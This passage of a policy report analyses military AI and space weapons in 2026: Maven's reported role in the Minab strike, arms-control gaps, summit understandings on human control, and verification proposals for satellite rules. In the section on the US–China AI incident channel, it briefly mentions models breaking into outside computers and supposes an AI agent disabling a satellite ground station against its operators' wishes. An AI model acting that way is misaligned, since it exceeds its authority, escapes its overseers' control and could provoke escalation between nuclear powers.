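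Fear of their own vulnerability did not make wargame players rush to use nuclear weapons, though it encouraged some to delegate launch authority or automate their response. Teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much were more dangerous, because they attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. If the same holds in space, an AI program that overestimates the chance of blinding an enemy's satellites could be more dangerous than one that overestimates the threat to one's own. This is a guess, because a disabled satellite may not alarm people in the same way as a hacked computer.

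### Maven in the Iran war

Maven had grown from an image-recognition program into a broad targeting system by the time the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) puts the dead at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). As of September, the American military had not officially accepted responsibility.

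AI's part in the strike is less clear. The main evidence is a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, the review found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI all contributed. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blamed AI therefore overstates the review's findings. Bloomberg also reported that Maven recommended the school as a target, which is the most direct link between the software and the deaths.

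Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show how carefully the person checked the recommendation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, says that investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

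The pace of the campaign did not in itself make checking impossible. Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours, which a team with 21 analysts on duty around the clock could finish in a day. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, which would have left more time to check them. The reported staff cuts may therefore have mattered as much as the software's speed. A Ukrainian drone developer interviewed in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger in semi-autonomous warfare.

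*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Software could do this well if it flags old images or compares them with newer ones. But if the checking program relies on the same outdated database as the program that chose the target, it will approve the same mistake.

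Minab offers only limited evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers. American commanders set the pace of their own attack, and Iran had neither nuclear weapons nor a serious ability to blind their satellites. In a confrontation with China or Russia, the enemy would jam sensors and plant false data, and leaders would probably spend far longer on each of a few grave decisions than on any one of 1,000 targets. It is also impossible to say whether the campaign would have caused fewer mistakes without Maven.

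Outdated data can lead to mistaken strikes even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Officials had misidentified the building, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. China suspended military contacts with the United States but did not retaliate with force. A similar mistake would be harder to contain in a war over Taiwan. A targeting database might list a satellite ground station as serving only conventional forces after Chinese nuclear forces had begun to use it. AI software could then recommend the station as an ordinary target, and a commander could approve the strike without knowing that it would cut links to nuclear weapons.

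## What the major powers have agreed and where they differ

The United States, China and Russia have no agreement that limits conventional weapons in orbit or covers AI in space operations. The main rule they share is in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A few narrower commitments apply to only one or two of them. In 2026 their leaders announced talks on nuclear risks, AI and military communications, but what they published does not mention space.

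### The rules in force

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty, to which all three powers are parties, forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It does not cover conventional weapons, so neither the orbital weapons that Meink acknowledged in September nor the interceptor that China tested in October breaks it. It also does not cover anti-satellite missiles on the ground. Article IX requires a government to consult others before doing anything in space that might seriously interfere with their activities, but governments have hardly ever used it.

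If the United States is right that Russia is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, Russia would break the Outer Space Treaty by putting the weapon in orbit, but not by developing it on the ground. A separate 1963 treaty bans the United States and Russia from setting off nuclear explosions in space, but China never joined it. In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained, and Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space.

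The United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. More than 30 countries have since made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting it, while China and Russia voted against. The promise would have ruled out the tests that produced most of the weapons debris now in orbit, but it covers only tests, so a country that has made it may still build such a missile, use it in a war, or test a weapon fired from another satellite. The United States could therefore build the destructive weapons that General Whiting asked for in August without breaking its promise, as long as it didn't test them by launching a missile at a satellite.

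In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has not joined them. The statement is political, does not define control, and applies only to the final decision. A government could let software judge whether missiles were on their way, or let it fire conventional weapons at satellites, without contradicting the statement.

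A less famous agreement, made between Washington and Moscow in 1971, comes closest to addressing the danger that Acton describes. It requires each side to notify the other immediately, before drawing conclusions, if it detects signs of interference with its missile-warning systems or related communications that could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement does not forbid the interference itself. The United States has no such agreement with China, so neither would be obliged to notify the other in a crisis over Taiwan.

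| Commitment | Which of the three have made it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | All three | Ordinary weapons in orbit, anti-satellite missiles |
| Agreement on notifying interference with warning systems, 1971 | United States and Russia | The interference itself |
| Pledge against destructive missile tests, 2022 | United States | Use in war, weapons fired from orbit |
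| Statement on human control of nuclear use, 2024 | United States and China | Warning software, conventional weapons |

Jamming falls under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Members may not cause harmful interference, but the ITU's constitution leaves them largely free to run military radio equipment as they like. At a conference in Geneva in September 2025, the head of the ITU warned about deliberate jamming and spoofing (Mai and Mathe, 2025, *2025 Outer Space Security Conference Report*). She also said that accidental interference is increasing, partly because there are more satellites and their operators do not always coordinate. A satellite owner who detects interference therefore has more accidental causes to rule out than before.

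### What ended with New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It also protected some satellites, because each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for the satellites and other sensors that check compliance from a distance. Every major nuclear arms treaty between the two countries since 1972 had included such a promise. The last such promise in a treaty limiting their arsenals ended when New START expired on 5 February 2026.

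The promise covered only satellites that counted missiles and bombers, not those used for warning, navigation or communications, and it never bound China. But an imaging satellite that counts launchers can also help to target them, so in practice the clause also protected satellites with a military use. If Russia had aimed its Peresvet lasers at an American imaging satellite, the United States could have called it a breach of the treaty. It would now have to rely on more general rules, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, and it is doubtful that dazzling a camera for a few minutes counts as force.

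New START also barred each side from concealing weapons in ways that stopped the other from counting them, with exceptions for shelters and normal practices at missile bases. With that rule gone, Russia is free to use nets, decoys and disguised lorries. This could strengthen its second-strike force, but American analysts will be less sure how many missiles Russia has and may assume a higher number.

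The United States and Russia no longer have any treaty obligation to leave each other's satellites alone. The loss is greater because satellites had become the main way for each side to count the other's missiles after other checks stopped. The two countries last inspected each other's bases in early 2020, before the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023.

### Beijing in May and Washington in September

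For the rest of 2026, American diplomats sought a broader agreement than New START. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said in April that Washington had given Russia and China detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing. Diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed, according to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026). After meeting Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, Trump said that he had raised "denuclearization" and received a very positive response. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, did not mention nuclear arms control in his account of the visit.

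The US and Chinese governments agreed on the phrase "strategic stability", though they meant different things by it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and rare earths, but neither AI nor space. Its only references to nuclear weapons concern Iran and North Korea. But the presidents had also discussed AI and agreed that their governments would start talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

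Xi's state visit to Washington began on 23 September, nine days after Meink disclosed the American weapons in orbit. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results. Two of them bear on the risk of war:

- A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange planned for November, and a channel through which the governments can communicate about AI incidents.
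- A promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The list also includes two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but nothing about space.

The AI channel grew out of worries about powerful AI systems in general, while American companies were disclosing that their models had broken into outside computers. It could still matter for satellites. If an AI agent disabled a Chinese satellite ground station against the wishes of the agent's operators, Washington could use the channel to explain this before Beijing blamed the American military. But the published list does not define an incident or specify who would answer a call. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for the incident line beforehand.

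Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was more doubtful. She said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult.

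### The working group of 2–3 November

The military talks continued in Washington on 2 and 3 November, when a working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time. China's defence ministry, quoted by Global Times (2026), said the two sides had discussed how to strengthen communication and avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation". The ministry did not announce that the memorandum was finished, or mention AI or satellites.

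Altman reports that independent observers have matched the path of the satellite that fired China's interceptor to a missile test from Taiyuan on 31 October. Nobody has confirmed the connection, but if the observers are right, officers from the two countries met to discuss miscalculation two days after China had fired a weapon from orbit and tried to disguise it. Either side may have raised the test privately. The Chinese account contains no sign of this, and the Pentagon did not publicly confirm the test until 1 December.

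The United States and China agreed in 2014 on how their warships should behave when they meet, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. They have no similar rules for spacecraft, though their space agencies sometimes talk. In October 2025 a NASA official said that China's agency had, for the first time, warned NASA of a possible collision and offered to move its satellite. Such contact helps when two civilian operators both want to avoid a crash, but it would be much less useful if one of the satellites were military and had come close on purpose.

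### What Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Xinhua published their joint text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three of its four points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

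The declaration promises a dialogue, which is new for the three countries together, but gives no timetable for it. Reagan and Gorbachev first used its sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and all three powers repeated it in January 2022, weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Putin said after the declaration that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

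China has traditionally refused to negotiate on nuclear arms until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat this condition in his published remarks. He may simply have left it out for the occasion. Trump told Fox News that morning that Chinese leaders ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up. Two thousand weapons would be more than half of the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, which suggests that China still holds to the condition in private.

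The agreement on AI came from a separate meeting between Trump and Xi that day, and the two sides' accounts differ:

| Source | What it reports about AI |
|---|---|
| Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI |
| Trump | He and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI are good |
| Chinese account | Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control |

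AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the understanding to CNBC the next day. He said that "super intelligence" or SI, the administration's preferred term for AI, "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and called the understanding one of the main achievements of the trip.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for human control, but not that the two men agreed to it, and does not link it to the military. Bessent may still be right, because governments often leave things out of their summaries. But nobody can hold China to a promise it has not publicly made. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the understanding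 would work.

Even if Beijing confirmed Bessent's version word for word, its effect in space would depend on two undefined terms, "major" and "involved". A satellite that automatically dodges a missile is probably not taking a major military action, while a barrage of interceptors probably is. Automatic jamming of a communications satellite could count as either. An officer who approves each shot is involved, but arguably so is one who switched the system to automatic an hour earlier. General Guetlein's plan to automate more of Golden Dome as a threat accelerates could be compatible with this broader reading of "involved".

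The understanding is broader than the one from Lima because it extends beyond nuclear weapons, but its wording is weaker. It refers to human involvement rather than human control, which may mean only that a person is present, not that the person can refuse.

### Between Shenzhen and Miami

Within days of the summit, German media reported that Russia might soon deploy a nuclear-armed anti-satellite weapon. The German authorities said that they took the reports seriously but did not explicitly confirm them (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). Moscow denies the reports, but if they are true, Russia was close to breaking the most important rule in space when Putin signed a declaration on nuclear risks.

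On 1 December a Pentagon official confirmed the Chinese test and said it showed that space is "broadly recognized and treated as a warfighting domain". Asked about the test the same day, Trump said the United States also tests weapons in space and is well ahead of both rivals. He did not accuse China of breaking any promise, and China had not broken one. Four days later Admiral Paparo called the test a challenge that "we must answer".

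Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that tariffs are their main unfinished business. In Shenzhen they also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship of strategic stability. The plan would be an obvious place to mention satellites, but there is no public sign that either government intends to do so.

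### The UN talks on an arms race in space

Governments have discussed an arms race in outer space at the United Nations since the 1980s without agreeing on a treaty. By 2024 they were so divided over method that the UN had approved two rival working groups, a British-led one to discuss responsible behaviour and a Russian-led one to work towards a binding treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly merged them into a single group, which may consider both approaches and has a mandate until 2028.

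The merger ended the duplication, but the dispute continued. Arguments over procedure took up much of the group's first months in 2025, and by the end of its second year it had produced neither a treaty nor agreed rules. It works by consensus, so any one of the three powers can block a result. The United States previously prevented an expert group from agreeing on a report in 2019, and Russia did the same to a working group in 2023. Another expert group reached consensus in 2024, though largely by listing ideas on which governments still disagreed.

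The discussion that Mai and Mathe summarise shows why threats in space are hard to define even when states act in good faith. One speaker at the Geneva conference proposed that a threat requires intent, behaviour and harm. By this definition, withholding data that could have prevented a collision may be a threat. The definition also requires someone to judge intent, which orbital data alone could not establish when Kosmos 2612 approached an American satellite. Another speaker argued that an anti-satellite weapon test can threaten one country while serving as a deterrent for the country conducting it. Robin Geiss, the director of UNIDIR, warned at the same event that treating space as a place for war could encourage more tests, and within 15 months both the United States and China had tested weapons there.

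On AI, speakers suggested that people should oversee critical operations such as collision avoidance and that outsiders should be able to audit the software. One noted that governments have no universally accepted definition of AI. Negotiators of a treaty regulating "AI in space" would first have to decide whether the term covers a satellite that avoids debris by following a preprogrammed rule.

### UN votes on military AI

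The General Assembly has dealt with military AI separately from space. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on the subject, affirming that international law applies to military AI and asking governments for their views. China and the United States supported it, while Russia and North Korea voted against. A second resolution, adopted in 2025, concerned the dangers of AI in nuclear command and control, a subject closer to the risks of false warning. The United States and Russia both opposed it.

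That vote is largely consistent with US policy. Washington says it will keep humans in control of nuclear weapons but does not want the General Assembly to set terms for its command systems. Neither resolution is binding. Conferences outside the UN have not done much better. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a meeting in Spain endorsed a set of principles for military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

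### Rules for behaviour or a ban on weapons

The United States argues that a ban on space "weapons" would either miss the robotic arm on a repair craft, which could also damage a satellite, or forbid the repair craft altogether. It has therefore preferred rules that limit how countries behave. In 2021 the Pentagon told its forces to respect other countries' activities, limit long-lived debris, avoid harmful interference, keep a safe distance and communicate. Under Trump, officials speak more about winning in space than about such rules. Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the Space Force said in February, "You can't run away from a bully forever."

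China and Russia want a binding treaty. Their draft, first presented in 2008 and revised in 2014, would ban states from placing any weapon in outer space and from using or threatening force against objects there. In their view, voluntary rules leave the strongest country free to arm. American governments have replied that the draft has no means of checking compliance and would allow China and Russia to keep building ground-based anti-satellite missiles.

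Each side's proposal would restrict the other side more than itself, which explains why neither has been persuaded by the other's appeals to principle. In 2022 the United States gave up debris-making anti-satellite tests, which it had little need for because it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite with a missile designed for defence. China and Russia propose a ban on orbital weapons that would cover the interceptors Golden Dome depends on but not their own ground-based missiles. A ban on debris-making tests would still help everyone, and a ban on orbital weapons would remove some of the fastest threats to satellites.

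Some of the powers' actions also no longer match their stated positions. China's October test would almost certainly have broken the treaty that China proposes, which makes no exception for missile defence. The probable Russian weapon prototypes would have broken it too.

### Chinese objections and Russian conditions

When Trump presented Golden Dome in May 2025, the Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking "absolute security" at other countries' expense and said the plan would turn space into a battlefield and start an arms race there. China has the smallest nuclear force of the three powers, so a shield would weaken its ability to retaliate more than Russia's. China asks the other powers to match its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but that promise is a poor substitute for limits on missiles if an opponent doubts it.

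China also ties arms control to Taiwan. It held its only recent nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023, and declined to continue them because of American arms sales to the island. In May 2026 Trump said he was holding back a package of missile-defence weapons for Taiwan and called it "a very good negotiating chip". If he bargains with the package, talks on nuclear risk may become easier to start, but also easier for China to break off over the next sale.

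Russia links arms control to the whole of its relationship with the West. It said it suspended New START because it could not allow American inspectors onto its bases while Washington was helping Ukraine to defeat Russia. Washington had already broken off its dialogue with Moscow on strategic stability after the 2022 invasion. Russia also wants any future treaty to count British and French nuclear weapons and to cover missile defence.

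Russia has promised since 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space. That promise no longer applies once another country has done so, and Meink's speech gave Russian diplomats a new argument that this has happened.

Putin's last offer on New START linked nuclear limits to weapons in space. In September 2025 he offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, provided that the United States did the same and did nothing to upset the strategic balance. He cited American preparations to put interceptors in space as an example of what would upset it.

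## Which limits could be checked

Governments that dislike a proposed limit on space weapons often object that nobody could verify it, which is sometimes true and sometimes an excuse. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted to count the space shuttle as a weapon because it had a robotic arm and could bring satellites back to Earth. The Reagan administration later rejected such limits mainly because they might have restricted missile interceptors in orbit. According to Gleason (2024), an analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, the administration did not want to publicise that reason and cited the difficulty of verification instead.

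*Eyes on the Sky* (Porras, 2019) calls an agreement effectively verifiable if others can detect a militarily meaningful violation in time to deny the violator its benefits, so verification does not have to be perfect. How quickly they must detect it depends on the limit. The United States first raised doubts about a Russian missile under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 2013, but did not declare a material breach until December 2018. There may be time for such a dispute over a weapon that takes years to build and deploy, but there is none when a satellite is six hours from its target.

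### Behaviour, hardware and software

A limit can apply to what a satellite does, what it carries, or who or what decides its actions.

| Limit on | Example | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Minimum distance, no debris, no jamming | Orbits, fragments, radio noise | The purpose, and often the source of interference |
| Hardware | No interceptors in orbit | Launches, tests, the number and spread of satellites | What is inside each one |
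| Software | A person approves every shot | How fast the system reacts | Who or what made the decision |

Limits on behaviour are the easiest to check. Any country with good radars can see the debris from a destructive test or measure the distance between two satellites.

In *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control*, Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose a 15-year ban on testing or deploying anti-missile weapons in orbit. A single interceptor could pass for an ordinary satellite, but they argue that others could verify the ban because a useful missile defence needs hundreds of satellites in a distinctive pattern and a long series of tests against real missiles. But the ban would still allow anti-satellite weapons in orbit, so China's test in October 2026 would have breached it only if China was trying to hit the missile, and outsiders do not know whether it was.

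Tracking cannot reveal a nuclear warhead either. GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026) summarises a May 2026 meeting of specialists in Geneva. Several of them thought that one satellite with a gamma-ray detector could examine a suspicious payload without its owner's help. Taking an X-ray would require two inspecting satellites in line with the target, so the owner would have to cooperate. The closer an inspector gets, the less time it needs, so checking a limit on hardware may require getting closer than a distance rule allows.

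Limits on software are the hardest to check because operators can change a satellite's code in orbit. An inspector could examine the code before launch and record a digital fingerprint of it, but operators routinely send new software to satellites by radio. The neural network that steered InnoCube was only 105 kilobytes, which a 100-kilobit-per-second link could carry in about eight seconds. The inspector could request a fingerprint of the code currently on the satellite, but a computer running forbidden code could send a false one. Special chips could make the fingerprint harder to fake, if the inspecting country trusted whoever made them.

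Negotiators could try to turn a software limit into a hardware limit. Some nuclear weapons have locks that prevent anyone from arming them without a code, and a weapon in orbit could have a similar lock that opens only for a code from the ground. Inspectors could check the lock before launch, but they could not tell whether a person or a computer would send the code.

### No attacks on warning and nuclear-communications satellites

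Acton and MacDonald argue in *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (Defense One, 2021) that the three powers share an interest in protecting each other's most important satellites. The simplest rule would be a promise not to attack or interfere with satellites used for missile warning or nuclear communications. It would resemble the lapsed promise to leave treaty-monitoring satellites alone.

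Destroying, blinding, jamming or hacking a satellite would breach an agreement that protected it. The satellite's owner would usually notice the damage at once, but might need months to identify the attacker, and might never find a dormant program planted by a hacker. A country losing a conventional war would gain most by cheating, especially if it could jam or dazzle the satellite and deny responsibility.

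This promise would cover satellites that also help to fight conventional wars, so a country could protect its conventional operations by giving more satellites a nuclear role. Naming the protected satellites might also show an enemy which ones to attack. Acton and colleagues suggest reducing this second problem in their own proposal, a distance rule, by having the three governments exchange confidential lists of high-altitude satellites without saying which ones serve nuclear forces.

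### Notice and a minimum distance

Under that proposal, the United States, China and Russia would keep their satellites at least 700 km from each other's listed satellites in geostationary and certain elongated orbits. A country could move a satellite through another country's zone if it gave 24 hours' notice, stayed at least 250 km away and sent only one at a time. In January 2021, setting up the zones would have required moving only seven geostationary satellites.

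A breach would be fairly easy to detect. An attacker could cross from the edge of a zone to the centre in about a day using little fuel, or in six hours using as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. If the owner checks the area every three hours, they would have at least three hours' warning even of the faster approach. The exception for announced moves is a weakness, because an attacker starting from 250 km away at the faster speed could reach its target in about two hours, possibly between two checks.

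Each country would also want to check compliance itself. In *Space and Verification*, Harrison (2010) argues that China will not accept meaningful limits it cannot verify independently, so an agreement can cover only what the least capable major power can check. Acton and colleagues think the United States could probably already verify the zones, but are less sure about Russia and China.

A country planning a surprise attack would gain the most from breaking a limit on how close its satellites may come to another country's, but breaking it would warn the victim. The strongest objection to such a limit is that the United States, Russia and China may all want to be able to threaten each other's satellites. The United States would also have to keep its inspector satellites away from Russian and Chinese ones.

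The rule covers only government satellites in high orbits, so it would not have applied when Kosmos 2612 approached a commercial satellite in low orbit. A 700 km zone would be unworkable in low orbit because satellites in crossing orbits constantly pass within that distance of each other. *Concrete Measures and Language on Addressing Space Threats* (2026), from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, offered the UN working group draft text on uncoordinated close approaches more generally. VCDNP's *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026) suggests that governments could adopt separate measures first and later write the successful ones into a treaty.

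### A person behind every destructive act

Koskina's proposed treaty would ban uncontrolled autonomous attacks in space, and the understanding Scott Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit has a similar aim. A clear version of this limit would require a person to approve each act that destroys a satellite or a missile.

Governments do not agree on what human control means. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) report in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that Russia, in talks on autonomous weapons, rejects any notion of "meaningful" control. The Pentagon asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders a good deal of freedom.

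Outsiders could see little except how fast a system responded. If an interceptor fired two seconds after detecting a target, nobody could have considered that shot carefully, but its owner could reply that an officer had approved such shots in advance. Owners of orbital interceptors would gain most by cheating, because waiting 30 seconds for a decision can more than double the number of interceptors they need.

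The main objection is therefore that honest governments would obey the rule while others could secretly ignore it. UNIDIR (2025) proposes "demonstrative verification", in which a state proves its own compliance without waiting for a treaty. For example, it could invite foreign officers to watch an operator refuse to fire during an exercise. That would show that the system can wait for a person's approval, but not that it would do so in a war. The rule might still be worth having, because a government that adopts it has to train operators and give them a way to refuse.

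### A line for reporting malfunctions

Su and colleagues suggest hotlines for incidents involving military AI. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September could serve this purpose if they extended it to satellites. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the original proposal for that channel as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

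Concealing a serious malfunction or inventing one would be a breach. Tracking could expose some lies, such as a claim that a satellite had lost power when it was still manoeuvring. An attacker would gain by reporting a false malfunction, because the victim might wait for an explanation instead of moving its satellite.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too ambitious for the two governments at this stage. At talks in Geneva in 2024, they write, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted away from AI risks. They would rather have specialists exchange safety methods until some trust returns. This is a good argument against negotiating red lines now, but a weaker one against agreeing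 who will answer a call in a crisis. They would also consider a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens.

### Shared tracking data

At the Geneva meeting on nuclear weapons in orbit, the idea with the most support was to combine tracking data from governments and companies through an international body. Silverstein's *Verifying Compliance* also lists third-party data among the main ways countries have verified earlier agreements. In July, Secure World Foundation (2026) suggested to the UN working group that the Outer Space Treaty's existing duties could support more information sharing.

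If governments promised to share satellite positions and planned manoeuvres, withholding or falsifying them would be a breach. Other trackers could quickly expose a false position, but they would discover a secret manoeuvre plan only when the satellite moved. A government that wanted to hide a satellite or conceal how well its sensors work would gain by cheating.

The most serious objection is that a satellite's position does not show what it carries or why it moves. Distrust is another obstacle. Some participants in Geneva warned that rivals would call an American-led effort rigged, so neutral countries would need the data, and perhaps the technology, to reach their own conclusions.

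### A faulty satellite near a warning satellite

Suppose that during a tense week over Taiwan, a Chinese satellite starts drifting towards an American missile-warning satellite in geostationary orbit. American trackers notice it 700 km away, closing at about 8 metres per second, so it would arrive in roughly a day. Beijing says that the navigation software has failed. Each of the five rules would help Washington in a different way:

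| Rule | What Washington could ask | What it could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack or interference | Whether China still honours its promise | Nothing new | Protest, but prove no breach before any harm |
| Notice and distance | Why China gave no notice | The craft crossing the 700 km line | Declare a breach a day before arrival and move its satellite |
| Human control | Whether a person ordered the approach | Nothing | Very little, since an approach destroys nothing |
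| Malfunction line | When the fault began, and whether the engine is off | Whatever readings China sends | Agree which satellite moves, and in which direction |
| Shared tracking | Where China thinks the craft is | Whether the engine has fired again | Show other countries the evidence |

The United States can compare China's account of what a satellite is doing with the satellite's movements, even though it cannot inspect the software. If China says it has shut down the engine, the satellite should drift along a path that both sides can calculate. A burn that changed its speed by one metre per second would put it about 3.6 km off that path after an hour. China could also share the satellite's readings as they arrive, and American trackers could check whether the engine firings in the data match the changes in speed they measure.

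Even a perfect match would not prove that the failure was real, because an attacker could also let a satellite coast towards its target. Moving the American satellite is a better test, because a craft that has lost control cannot follow. With 20 hours left, changing the American satellite's speed by less than one metre per second would shift it 50 km and hardly alter its view of the Earth. If the other craft does follow, either Beijing's account is false or the faulty software is still steering it, and Washington has to treat it as a threat in both cases.

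If the trackers first noticed the craft 1 km away, it would arrive in about two minutes, too soon for any of these checks. The distance rule is the most useful of the five in this case because it gives the others time to work.

### What the navies learned

The best model for such rules may be the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships had been following and harassing each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement told captains to keep clear of ships they were watching, forbade them to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers, and required notice of dangerous exercises. It set no minimum distance. The Soviets had wanted one, but the American navy preferred to rely on captains' judgement.

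The agreement needed no inspectors, because the crews could see and photograph what happened. Naval officers, not politicians, reviewed incidents every year. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, even though the invasion ended the talks on anti-satellite weapons. The rules did not stop deliberate clashes. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because Moscow disputed their right to be there.

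A version of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement for space could forbid operators on the ground to point a laser at another country's satellite or reach for it with a robotic arm. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which Su and colleagues also recommend as a model, covered dangerous uses of lasers and interference with command networks. But sailors obeyed the rules at sea partly because a collision could kill them, and captains could signal each other directly. A satellite collision would not endanger its operators in the same way, and they may not know whom to call.

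The United States and China already hold similar reviews for ships and aircraft. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters, and exchanged ideas for the 2027 agenda. The two sides could add satellites to that agenda without a new treaty or a summit.

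### Hotlines that went unanswered

A malfunction line is useful only if someone with authority answers it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Some Chinese strategists think that such lines encourage American forces to take risks near China by making those risks seem safer, an objection that adding more lines would not remove.

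A line can also fail when both sides want to use it. In September 2016, aircraft of the American-led coalition in Syria mistakenly bombed Syrian government forces. A Russian officer called the line meant to prevent such accidents, but waited for his usual contact instead of giving the message to whoever answered. During the 27-minute delay, the aircraft carried out 15 of their 37 strikes. The satellite in the Taiwan case, moving at 8 metres per second, would travel 13 km in that time, so the same delay would be harmless if it were 700 km away but far too long if it were 1 km away.

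The hotline between Moscow and Washington has worked better, partly because operators test it every hour. The American and Chinese militaries are still working out how to communicate in a crisis. According to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), their officials discussed additional channels in early November. In mid-November, the Russian magazine Profile cited a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the planned memorandum on crisis communication. To cover satellites, the memorandum would need to name an office that is always staffed and let the person on duty take the message.

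### Using AI to check compliance

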